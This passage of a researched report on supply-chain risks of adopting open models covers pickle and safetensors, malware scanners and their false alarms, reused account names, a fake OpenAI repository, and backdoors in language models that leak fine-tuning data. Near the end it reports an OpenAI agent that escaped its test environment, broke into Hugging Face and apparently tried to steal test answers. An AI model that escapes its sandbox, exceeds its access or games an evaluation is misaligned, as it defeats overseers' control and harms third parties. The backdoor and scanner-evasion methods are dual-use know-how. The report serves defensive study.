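Safetensors is a file format that stores only weights and simple metadata, such as the name and dimensions of each array. A program that reads a safetensors file copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the `print` example would be impossible in a safetensors file.

PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting makes pickle files safer to open. It allows only instructions for rebuilding arrays and basic values such as numbers and text, and blocks all other imports, so it would stop the `print` example at step 1. The adopter has to supply the network's design separately, usually from a library they already trust.

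Safetensors is the better choice for a model that many people will use, because a safetensors file can't run code in any program that reads it correctly. The safety of a pickle file depends on how each person loads it. Even after one engineer has opened the file safely, a colleague with an old script that uses `weights_only=False` could run any code it contains.

Restricted loading also rejects some harmless models, which gives engineers a reason to turn it off. In a test cited by Qin and colleagues, PickleBall, another restricted loader, failed to open 51 of 252 harmless models. Many of the 51 were YOLO models, a popular family for detecting objects in images. These models use some of the same functions that attackers do.

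Neither method protects an adopter from the rest of the repository. A model with safetensors weights can still come with Python code or a dangerous configuration file, as the Transformers flaw showed. Loading libraries can also have bugs, and Digregorio and colleagues concluded that no file format alone can guarantee safe loading. Many practitioners they surveyed still trusted security-oriented settings.

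Adoption figures for safetensors vary because researchers count different things. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 418 of 4,889 commits (recorded changes to a repository), or 9%, added safetensors files. This is not the share of models that used the format, because one repository can have many commits and most commits change something else. Qin and colleagues counted repositories and found pickle in only 9.3% of recent popular ones. Together with the 59% of files in the 2024 count, this suggests that pickle is becoming less common among models people use, though the samples are too different to measure the decline.

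Hugging Face's own conversion tool produced 95.7% of the 418 commits. The tool had to open the original pickle file to convert it, and in February 2024 HiddenLayer showed that a malicious model could hijack the service when the tool opened its file. An adopter who converts a pickle file faces the same problem, because the conversion could run code even though the resulting safetensors file would contain none. The adopter should therefore do the conversion on an isolated computer.

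The fraud vendor may need a format other than Safetensors, which suits neural networks, because many fraud classifiers use decision trees. XGBoost, a popular library for decision trees, can save a model as JSON, a plain text format, without executable code. For scikit-learn models, Digregorio and colleagues describe two alternatives to pickle. ONNX limits a model to a fixed set of mathematical operations, but it cannot represent every scikit-learn model. Skops blocks unfamiliar types of object until the user approves them, so its protection depends on whether the user can recognise a dangerous type.

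### How scanners decide, and how often they are wrong

Most scanners read a pickle file without running it and check the functions it names against a list. Some flag any file that names a forbidden function, but they miss dangerous functions that nobody has thought to add to the list. Others flag any function that isn't on a list of permitted ones, so they also flag harmless functions from less common libraries.

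A second approach is to work out what the instructions would do. MalHug, for example, checks whether code collects information about a computer and then passes it to a function that sends data over the network. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, imitates Python's handling of the stack without making risky calls. It records how the file would use each suspicious function, and a language model then judges whether that use looks like normal rebuilding or an attack.

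A third type of scanner loads the model and records what it does. This can reveal behaviour that is hard to spot in the file's instructions, but it also runs any malicious code in the file. Qin and colleagues left one such tool, ModelTracer, out of their comparison because it was unsafe to run on their own computer.

Researchers tested DITTO and three established scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Hugging Face uses one of the three, PickleScan, along with an antivirus program and other companies' scanners.

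| Scanner | How it decides | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Forbidden and permitted lists | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Permitted list | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Imitated loading, then a language model | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only files that a scanner could read, which makes PickleScan's result look better than it was. Seven of the malicious files had packaging that none of the three established scanners could read, and the researchers counted these as unscanned rather than missed. Had they counted them as missed, PickleScan's miss rate would have been at least 7 of 92, or 7.6%. An adopter should treat a missing scan result as a failure, just like a warning.

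DITTO's results also need caution, because its developers assembled the test files themselves and included two attacks of a kind they had discovered. DITTO missed 24 malicious files when it used GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The 24 were obvious demonstrations that did little harm, but the difference shows that changing the language model can change which files the scanner flags as malicious. An attacker might also write text into a file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in a small preliminary test, but its developers accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

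False alarms are a serious problem because malicious files are so rare. If pickle files were malicious at the rate Zhao and colleagues found among all models, one in 7,800, then 100,000 of them would include about 13 malicious files. DITTO, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, would also flag about 700 harmless files, and PickleScan, at 28.7%, would flag about 28,700. Most companies evaluate far fewer models, but even a small team would soon learn to ignore warnings that were nearly always wrong.

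Hugging Face's own labels have the same problem. Among the popular repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, Hugging Face had labelled 21 pickle files "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found them harmless. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`, a Python function for fetching a named part of an object. Two years earlier, Zhao and colleagues had found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in model files, none of them malicious. However, attackers sometimes use the function, so a scanner that ignored it would be easier to evade.

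These labels are still worth checking, because the sample covered recent repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and a malicious model might be more likely to turn up in an obscure one. If the fraud vendor saw an "unsafe" label, it should ask an engineer to find out which function caused it, without loading the file.

Scanners can miss harmful code in several ways. Some cannot open unusual packaging that a loading library can handle. Others fail on damaged files, even though Python may run the harmful instructions before it reaches the damage. A scanner can also misidentify a function if earlier instructions change what a later one refers to. In tests of this last problem, ModelScan read both of the researchers' sample files but detected neither attack.

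Pickle scanners do not check the configuration files or Python code elsewhere in a repository, so the vendor needs to review those separately. They also cannot find a backdoor in the weights, because such a backdoor needs no extra code to work.

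## Where a model came from, and how flawed copies spread

A malware scanner checks a file's contents, but it can't show whether the file came from the publisher the adopter expected. Most programs rely on the model's name to identify the publisher.

### How a program finds a model

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's account name and the model's own name. For example, a program that asks for `riskteam/fraud-model` (an invented name) gets `fraud-model` from the account `riskteam`. The program can also specify a revision, a particular version from the repository's history. Otherwise, it gets the newest version.

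An account name belongs to only one account at a time, but it doesn't identify the people who run the account, and they can change. The table shows four ways an adopter can end up with the wrong files.

| Problem | How it could happen to `riskteam/fraud-model` | Could an engineer notice from the name? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | Someone opens the account `risk-team` and uploads a model with the same title | Yes, by comparing the two names closely |
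| False claim of identity | An account with another name copies the model card and poses as the official publisher | Yes, if the engineer knows the genuine account |
| Reused account name | The publisher deletes its account and someone else registers `riskteam` | No |
| Changed files | The publisher, or an intruder in its account, uploads different weights | No |

### The fake OpenAI release of May 2026

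In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). The fraud vendor might well want such a model, for example to strip customers' names from payment notes before training on the notes.

An account called Open-OSS published a fake version of an OpenAI model, and the fake reached about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script from it.

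The script first displayed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, which led to password-stealing malware being installed on Windows computers. On Linux and macOS, this step failed without an error message.

Because the command was on another website, the attacker could change what the script installed without editing the repository. A scan of the repository's files would not have covered the malware itself, and an adopter who had pinned the repository to one version would still have received whatever the attacker was distributing that day.

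HiddenLayer examined the names of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository and concluded that its likes and downloads were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the names, 504 consisted of a first name, a last name and digits, and 153 consisted of an adjective, a noun and digits. Only ten followed neither pattern.

The evidence of inflation is much stronger for the likes than for the downloads. HiddenLayer gave no similar breakdown of the downloads, so its report doesn't show how many real people downloaded the repository. But the inflated figures took it to first place on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories, where real users were more likely to find it. An adopter should therefore give little weight to a sudden burst of downloads.

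Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a second publisher, which on 24 April had uploaded six repositories containing nearly the same script. The repositories' titles used well-known names such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password and access key stored on it.

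### Account names that someone else can register

An engineer could have spotted the fake Privacy Filter by checking the account name, but that check fails if an attacker takes over the genuine name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how this could happen.

When a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the old account name. The new owner could then upload a model under the old model's name, and any program that still used that account and model name would download the new owner's files.

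If a publisher simply deletes its account, adopters might get some warning, because their programs would fail to download the model until someone registered the name again. They would get no warning if the publisher had first transferred the model to another account, perhaps after a company takeover. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so downloads continue to work. If the publisher then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and programs download the attacker's model instead.

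The researchers tested this on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On each, they found models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the abandoned account names, uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell and deployed it through the cloud service. Both attempts gave them access to the environment that ran the model. On Vertex AI, this was an isolated container with limited reach. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the deployed model's endpoint, which they described as a first foothold in a customer's cloud environment.

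The researchers deployed the models themselves and removed the malicious code afterwards. They did not report an attack by anyone else, but they found thousands of open-source projects, some of them popular, that referred to models under names an attacker could register.

After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google started checking every day for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocking their deployment on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano described no comparable change at Microsoft or Hugging Face, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

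Reused names are a particular risk for the fraud vendor. If the team behind its undocumented model has broken up, nobody may be looking after the account, and a former member could delete it without knowing that a company depends on it.

### Flagged models in other people's software

A program can also load a risky model from the account its developer intended. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) measured how far such models had spread, starting with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The flags covered code that could run when a model loaded, unsafe operations that could run when it made predictions, and backdoors built into its network's design.

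The researchers searched GitHub for the exact name of each model. They then used Hugging Face's base-model tags to find derivatives, and searched the code of Spaces, the small applications that users host on Hugging Face.

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models involved | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages from GitHub projects | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
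| Derivatives on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives, with 22,963 downloads in total |
| Applications on Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A flag does not prove that a model is malicious. Protect AI's scanner assigns its labels automatically, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how reliable those labels are. Scanners often flag harmless files, as Qin and colleagues found with Hugging Face's "unsafe" labels.

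Similarly, a program may mention a model without loading it, for example in a comment or a list of options that nobody selects. The model mentioned most often in the study, with 976 occurrences in 350 repositories, was one that Hugging Face made for testing software. The 5,040 repositories therefore only might use a flagged model, and the study did not find that any of them had been attacked.

The figures also miss some real use, because the search could not find names that a program assembles while it runs or anything in a company's private code. Many publishers leave out the base-model tag, so there are probably more than 419 derivatives.

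#### How developers load the models

The researchers analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 of the repositories, excluding test files, to see what programs did with the models. They replaced each flagged model's name with the same marker and mapped how the marker moved through the program. Software then searched the maps for patterns that recurred across projects.

After removing duplicates, the researchers had 195 patterns, which they sorted into four types. In the simplest, the program passed the model's name directly to a function that downloads or loads it. In another, it first stored the name in a variable, and in a third, it passed the name through one of the project's own functions. In the fourth, the program loaded the model only under certain conditions, such as when the computer didn't already have a copy. None of the patterns checked who had published the model or whether its files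 had changed.

This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but not that nobody makes them. The software looked for the most frequent patterns, so it could have missed a check that only a few careful projects used. The researchers also removed most text values from their maps to simplify them. A fixed revision is normally written as text, so they may have removed it too. A company might also check a model before its programmers use it, and that check would not appear in their code.

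The researchers then checked whether programs loaded flagged models in a way that could trigger the reported problem. They judged 553 of the 554 relevant loading steps unsafe. Most involved files that could run code when loaded. In 272 of these cases, the loading function had no suitable safeguard, and in 261 the programmer had turned off an available safeguard or not specified it.

These figures may be somewhat too high, because a safeguard can be active even if the programmer doesn't set it explicitly. For example, the 553 include 16 Keras loading steps with no safe-mode setting, although Keras turns safe mode on by default for its newer file format.

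#### One model's path through the ecosystem

The study's main example is `lxyuan/distilbert-student` (a shortened name), a multilingual sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run code when loaded. Nguyen and colleagues found its name 594 times in 449 GitHub repositories and in 82 Spaces. Five of the repositories published container images (ready-to-run software packages) for production use.

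One of these projects was Activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks. But the reference is in a TypeScript file, and pickle is a Python format, so the code probably does not open the pickle file on the user's computer. It may call an outside service to run the model.

Other publishers had fine-tuned the classifier into 24 derivatives, which had 11,925 downloads in total. Only four had switched to safetensors. Most had not been scanned, and scans of several others produced warnings about their pickle files. The paper calls the original a confirmed malicious model because of the scanner's result, but describes no inspection of the file, so the model may be harmless.

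Even if the original file contained malicious code, models derived from it would not necessarily contain that code. Fine-tuning software normally loads the weights into memory, adjusts them and writes them to a new file. Any malicious code in the old file would run on the computer of the person doing the fine-tuning, but the software would not normally copy it into the new file. Re-uploading the original file would pass the code on.

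Flaws in a model's weights spread more easily than dangerous file formats do. An adopter can remove a dangerous format by converting the model, but conversion leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged. If a fraud-detection model had learned to ignore small repeated payments, a model derived from it could have the same weakness, unless further training happened to correct it.

### What hashes, pinned revisions and signatures prove

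A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. Changing a single weight from 0.50 to 0.51 produces a completely different hash. If the fraud vendor records a hash when it tests a model and gets the same hash a month later, it can be practically certain that the file hasn't changed.

The vendor needs a hash for every file it uses, because swapping the "fraud" and "legitimate" labels in the configuration would not change the hash of the weights. The vendor should also keep the hashes somewhere other than the hub, because an intruder who could replace a model there might be able to replace the published hash too.

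Pinning means telling a program to load one fixed revision instead of the newest. On Hugging Face, the revision should be the long identifier of a commit, not a label such as `main`, which moves to each new version. Pinning also helps with reused account names. If an attacker registers `riskteam` and creates a new repository, it will not contain the old commit, so the download should fail and alert the vendor.

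A cryptographic signature connects a file to the holder of a secret key. The publisher uses the key to sign the file's hash, and adopters check the signature with a matching public key. If someone changes the file after that, the check fails.

| Check | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash recorded by the adopter | The file is identical to the one the adopter recorded | Who made the file, or whether it was safe in the first place |
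| Pinned revision | The program is requesting the same version of the repository each time | That this version is safe, or that its code fetches nothing from elsewhere |
| Valid signature | The holder of a particular key signed exactly this file | Who holds the key, unless the adopter has confirmed it separately, or whether the model works as claimed |

None of these checks would have made the fake Privacy Filter safe. Its publisher could have signed the files with its own key, and the signature would have been valid. Checking signatures would have exposed the fake only if the adopter had required one from OpenAI. For an undocumented model, the vendor may not know whose signature to require.

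Adopters have to set up most of these protections themselves. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Hugging Face recommends pinning a specific commit but does not enforce it. To save time, its dataset library does not check downloaded files against their expected hashes by default. Programmers who use ordinary software packages can record the exact version and hash of each package in a lock file, and they have tools that warn them about known flaws. Nguyen and colleagues write that the equivalents for AI models do not exist or are not yet mature.

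The researchers found no signature checks in any of their patterns, so signing was not a routine part of loading a model in the projects they studied, which mentioned models flagged by January 2026. They cite signing as a measure that other researchers have proposed. Signed models may be more common than these results suggest, because the researchers examined adopters' code and did not count how many publishers sign their models. An adopter can record its own hashes whether or not the publisher signs anything.

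The vendor can also copy the tested files to its own storage and load them from there, as Saraf and Balassiano recommend for sensitive systems. Later changes on the hub, including fixes, would then not affect its product, so the vendor would have to check for corrections itself.

### The hub as a shared point of failure

An adopter can depend on Hugging Face without visiting it. Google's Kaggle offers thousands of models that originated there, and Vertex AI and Azure also offer models from Hugging Face. Nguyen and colleagues found that programs written for Keras, TensorFlow and several other libraries often used the same Hugging Face download functions. A warning built into those functions could therefore protect many users at once, though a successful attack on the hub could harm as many.

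An AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping the environment in which OpenAI was testing how well AI can find and exploit software flaws. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which the company's staff conclude that the agent was trying to cheat by stealing the test's answers. They recovered records of about 17,600 actions it took from 9 to 13 July.

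Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several of the company's credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It had also checked its container images and software packages and found them clean.

Hugging Face published a more detailed report on 27 July. The only customer content the agent had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, and Hugging Face said that no other public models or datasets were affected. But the agent had gained write access to Hugging Face's source code, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the report by the IT company noze. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to the code, and its published packages and container images had the expected hashes.

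These findings make widespread tampering with hosted models unlikely, but they do not prove that every model was untouched. The matching hashes were for Hugging Face's own software, not the millions of models other people had uploaded. Dubach also points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package does not show that the intruder could not have made one.

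At the end of July, noze noted that no independent forensic investigation had confirmed Hugging Face's account. OpenAI (2026) said on 29 July that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping it check what its models had done in its own network and Hugging Face's.

An adopter that had recorded a model's hashes before 9 July could download the same revision again and compare the hashes. If they matched, it would know that its model had not changed, without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

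## How an adopted model can leak data

A model's weights can leak data even if the file comes from the right publisher, matches its recorded hash and contains no hostile code. The software around the model can also leak data. The right precautions depend on whose data is at risk and who could receive it.

| Data at risk | Who might receive it | How it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Records the adopter uses for fine-tuning | The publisher, or anyone else who can query the fine-tuned model or obtain its weights | Fine-tuning leaves traces of the records in the weights |
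| Records from the model's earlier training | The adopter's staff, customers and other users | The model repeats material it memorised before the adopter downloaded it |
| Inputs to the running model | Whoever controls the code around the model, or a remote service that the code calls | The code or service copies the inputs elsewhere |

The fraud vendor has the most to lose in fine-tuning, because it trains on its customers' transactions. Organisations often regard training on their own computers as a privacy barrier, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*. The training data stays on the organisation's computers, but the finished model carries traces of the records, and outsiders may be able to use the model.

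A fine-tuned model can leak some of its training data even when nobody has tampered with it. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned four ordinary language models on three datasets. By questioning the models, they recovered between 1.2% and 3.1% of the training questions almost word for word, compared with at most 0.8% from the same models before fine-tuning. A privacy backdoor is tampering that increases this leakage so that an outsider can recover the adopter's fine-tuning data or learn something about it.

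### How fine-tuning can store a record in the weights

*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that a publisher can prepare a model so that fine-tuning copies individual training examples into its weights.

A neural network consists of many small calculating units. Each unit multiplies every number in its input by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more learned number, called the bias. In the simplest kind of unit that Feng and Tramèr used, a negative total becomes zero, so the unit has no effect on the model's answer. During fine-tuning, software measures the error in the model's answers, called the loss, and adjusts the weights and biases to reduce it.

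The researchers set the weights and bias of certain units so that very few training examples would give a positive total. Training leaves such a unit unchanged until one of those examples arrives. The software then updates the unit as follows:

1. The example, a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃, gives a positive total, so the unit becomes active.
2. The software calculates how fast the loss would change if the unit's output rose slightly. Call this rate g.
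3. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by x₁ times as much, so the loss changes at the rate g × x₁. A small increase in the bias raises the output by the same amount, so the loss changes at the rate g.
4. The software multiplies each rate by a small number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result. The first weight changes by −η × g × x₁ and the bias by −η × g.
5. Dividing the change in the weight by the change in the bias cancels η and g, and leaves x₁. The other weights give x₂ and x₃ in the same way.

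For example, suppose a payment record consists of three numbers between 0 and 1: 0.2 for the amount, 0.5 for the time of day and 0.9 for the age of the account. The unit starts with three weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5, so its total is 0.1 and it becomes active. If the learning rate is 0.1 and g is 20, the update looks like this:

| | Amount | Time of day | Account age | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
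| Value before the update | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Value after the update | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| Change | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Change divided by the change in bias | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | |

The last row is the original payment record. The publisher knows the starting values, so it can do this calculation if it obtains the fine-tuned weights. It doesn't need to know the learning rate or g.

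Training software usually processes examples in batches. The calculation still works if only one example in the batch activates the unit, because the others contribute nothing to either change. If two examples activate it, the result is a mixture of both.

Later training could also overwrite the stored record, so Feng and Tramèr designed each unit to work only once. In the payment example, the new weights and bias give a negative total for every possible record with values between 0 and 1. The unit therefore stays inactive, and later updates do not change it.

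The unit closes in this way only if g is positive and large. The researchers made this likely by giving the unit so much influence that, once active, it makes the model's answer practically random. A wrong answer closes the unit. If the answer happens to be correct, the unit stays open and later examples can corrupt the record. With 1,000 possible answers, a random answer is wrong 99.9% of the time. A fraud classifier with two possible answers would be wrong about half the time, so roughly half of the prepared units would probably fail.

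#### What the researchers recovered

Feng and Tramèr first tried this on a small network that sorts pictures into ten classes, using 64 prepared units. Most of the pictures they recovered were almost indistinguishable from the originals. They then adapted the method to two much larger models, ViT for images and BERT for text, and recovered dozens of training examples across several tasks. The images from ViT were grey but recognisable. The best sentences from BERT were correct except for a few stray words.

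The tampering made these larger models less accurate, which might deter some adopters. Units that failed to close could also ruin a model during fine-tuning, and the researchers reported only runs in which the model remained useful. They assumed the adopter would train a classifier and adjust all its weights. They did not test LoRA, a popular method that needs less computation because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

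The main attack also requires the fine-tuned weights. The researchers did recover a picture by sending fewer than 10,000 queries to a finished model, but only from the small network, and they assumed that an outsider could submit any numbers as input.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a finished model can reveal about any one training record. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

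P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A smaller ε ("epsilon") gives stronger privacy protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain payment was in the vendor's training data. Ignoring δ, if ε is 1, nothing the outsider learns from the model can raise that estimate above about 73%. If ε is 8, the estimate could rise to 99.97%.

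DP-SGD, the standard method for training models with differential privacy, limits how much each example can change the weights at each step and adds random noise. Its guarantee covers a worst case in which some weight changes only if a particular record is present and the attacker watches every step of training. Many developers thought this case too pessimistic and accepted weak guarantees, with ε above 8, because they expected much less leakage in practice.

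Feng and Tramèr built a tampered model with such a weight. An outsider who could only query the finished model learned almost as much as the guarantee allowed. The researchers tested this on image models with most weights frozen, which simplified the analysis.

The guarantee held, so differential privacy still protects an adopter whose base model is malicious. But the adopter should choose an ε that would be acceptable even if the model leaked as much as the guarantee allows, and an ε of 8 would give the fraud vendor little assurance.

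### Finding out whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. An outsider must already have the record to do this, so the attack does not reveal its contents, but it can still do harm. For example, if a vendor had trained a model only on confirmed frauds, learning that a named customer's payment was in the training data would show that someone had classed it as fraudulent.

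Models often make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, which can reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) showed in *Privacy Backdoors*, a separate paper with the same main title, that a publisher can make this difference much larger. For language models, they first trained the model to memorise the records of interest. Fine-tuning then strengthened its memory of those records that were also in the adopter's dataset, while its memory of the others tended to fade.

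They measured how many of the included records an outsider could identify while wrongly accusing only 1% of those that were not included.

| Model and records | Identified with an untampered model | Identified with a tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M, invented names and contact details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-Neo-125M, records from a public privacy dataset | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| ClinicalBERT, invented patients and diagnoses | 2.4% | 93.3% |
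| CLIP, ImageNet pictures | 18.8% | 50.3% |

Even a 1% error rate can make many of the matches wrong when few of the records were in the training data. Suppose an outsider has 10,000 payment records, of which the vendor used 100 to train a tampered model. At the rates for the public privacy dataset, the outsider would correctly identify about 87 of the 100 and wrongly identify 99 others, so more than half of the apparent matches would be wrong. With an untampered model, the outsider would find only about five of the 100.

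The experiment also made memorisation easier than it would often be in practice, because the researchers put ten copies of each record into the fine-tuning data for the GPT-Neo tests. A model would probably memorise a transaction less strongly if it appeared only once.

However, the tampered model in the privacy-dataset test also exposed 66.4% of similar records that the researchers had not targeted, so the publisher did not need to know every record in advance. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier attacks of this kind required someone to insert material into the victim's own dataset. Careful control of training data would prevent those attacks, but it does not protect against a base model that has already been altered.

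How much data leaks depends heavily on how the adopter trains and serves the model. When the adopter trained the tampered model with LoRA, the outsider identified 32.6% of the records in the training data. With versions of LoRA that also compress the base model, the figure fell to between 4.9% and 6.5%. Compressing the finished model to 4-bit numbers reduced it to 15.0%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Wen and colleagues found that outsiders could still identify 44.8% of the records when shown only the five most likely words and their probabilities.

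An outsider can also exploit a base model that nobody has altered. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes several attacks that compare a fine-tuned model with its original. Anyone can download the original if it is on a public hub, so an adopter who names its base model makes that comparison easier.

### Recovering the text of training queries

An outsider can recover fine-tuning data more directly from a model that writes text. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, trained models to respond to a secret instruction by repeating queries they had seen during training. They then fine-tuned the models on new data, as an adopter would, and found that the same instruction made the models output queries from the new data.

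Each training example pairs a user's query with the response the model should learn to give. For a fraud team's chatbot, the query might contain a customer's name, account and complaint, and the response might be a short recommendation. Recovering the queries could therefore expose most of the private information.

The researchers tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. Each test used 5,000 fine-tuning examples, either general instructions from the Dolly dataset or a mixture of finance questions and general instructions. Fewer than 0.3% of the queries also appeared in the data used to plant the backdoor.

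In the practical setting, the outsider did not know how the private queries began and guessed common opening words from public datasets. At best, the outsider recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 queries exactly. In the ideal setting, the outsider knew every opening word and how many queries began with it, and recovered 94.9% from the largest model.

Both results required a very large number of answers from the model. The practical test allowed 2,000 answers for each of up to 300 opening words, or as many as 600,000 in total. The 94.9% result used 200 answers for every private query, or a million in total. An adopter could make such an attack slower and easier to notice by limiting or monitoring queries.

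In one comparison on Dolly, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reproduced 39.6% of the queries exactly after tampering, compared with 9.1% for the unmodified version. The researchers also scored the best of ten answers by how much of a real query it matched before the first difference, with 100 meaning an exact copy.

| Model | Dolly, unmodified | Dolly, tampered | Finance, unmodified | Finance, tampered |
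|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 23.5 | 49.4 | 19.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 27.4 | 63.5 | 31.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.8 | 81.5 | 28.5 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 33.0 | 81.3 | 38.2 | 76.5 |

The tampering did not make the models noticeably worse at other tasks. The smaller Qwen model scored 71.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with and without the backdoor. An adopter who compared models only on accuracy would have had no reason to reject the backdoored version.

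#### Why the training loss matters

Software that fine-tunes a chatbot can calculate the loss on both the user's query and the response, or on the response alone. Including the query trains the model to predict the user's words, and it begins to memorise them. Zhang and colleagues used Hugging Face's TRL, a popular training library that included queries by default in the version they tested.

Leaving the queries out of the loss stopped the attack in the paper's test. The best-match score for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 63.5 to 14.3, lower than the unmodified model's score with queries included. This result, which appears in an appendix, is more encouraging than the paper's overall conclusion that no defence was satisfactory. An adopter can leave the queries out by changing a training setting, without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

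The setting does not protect private details in the responses, because the model still has to learn the responses. If the fraud team's chatbot were trained on replies containing customers' names and account numbers, it could memorise them. The adopter would need to remove such details from the data before training.

The other defences worked less well:

| Defence | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|
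| Differential privacy | The average match score fell from 50.9 to 1.3 or less, but accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6% |
| LoRA | The best-match score hardly changed for Qwen (63.1) and fell from 81.5 to 72.0 for the 8-billion-weight Llama |
| 8-bit compression after training | Little change |
| More passes through the training data | Leakage generally increased |
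| Additional safety training | Little protection: the score rose for Qwen and fell slightly for Llama |
| Asking the model to reveal its training data before adopting it | This gave a warning when the question resembled the secret instruction, but not when the instruction was unlike ordinary language |

The loss of accuracy with differential privacy was measured on one model and one difficult task, with only 5,000 training examples, so it may not be as large in other applications. Training with differential privacy also took about one and a half times as much memory and time. An adopter would want to test it on its own task before deciding whether to use it.

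#### A less successful repeat in 2026

Furukawa and Oprea ran the same kind of attack to compare it with one of their own, and recovered far less. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, they recovered between 0.22% and 5.74% of the training questions almost word for word. In six of the 12, the tampered model leaked less than an ordinary model after the same fine-tuning.

The two studies are not directly comparable. Furukawa and Oprea trained for three passes over the data instead of five, collected far fewer answers and started from models that had already been trained to follow instructions. Any of these differences could have reduced the leakage. But their results show that 76.3% is a poor forecast for any given adopter, even one that has downloaded a tampered model.

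One attack did not require a tampered model. It relied on an outsider contributing a few examples to the fine-tuning data, as users of a service might if the company trained on their conversations. With only 50 planted examples among about 5,000, data recovery from one Qwen model rose from 2.38% to 8.84%. In a similar test with 100 planted examples, the best of several filters missed most of them. A vendor that accepts training data from its customers therefore has to consider this risk even if it trusts its base model.

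Furukawa and Oprea also tested training on responses alone. This reduced near-verbatim leakage in all four setups they tried, although planted examples still increased it slightly in three of them. Training on responses alone is a useful precaution, but some data may still leak.

### What an outsider would need from the fraud vendor

These backdoors could expose the vendor's transactions only if the vendor fine-tuned a tampered model on them and an outsider then had a particular kind of access to the fine-tuned model.

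| Attack | Access the outsider needs | What the outsider learns | Would a hosted fraud classifier provide that access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr's stored records | The fine-tuned weights, except in the test on a small network | Whole training examples | No, unless the weights were stolen, published or given to a customer |
| Wen and colleagues' membership inference | A copy of the record in question and the model's scores | Whether the record was in the training data | Possibly, if customers can see detailed scores |
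| Zhang and colleagues' query recovery | A very large number of written answers | The text of training queries | No, if it returns only a score or a label |

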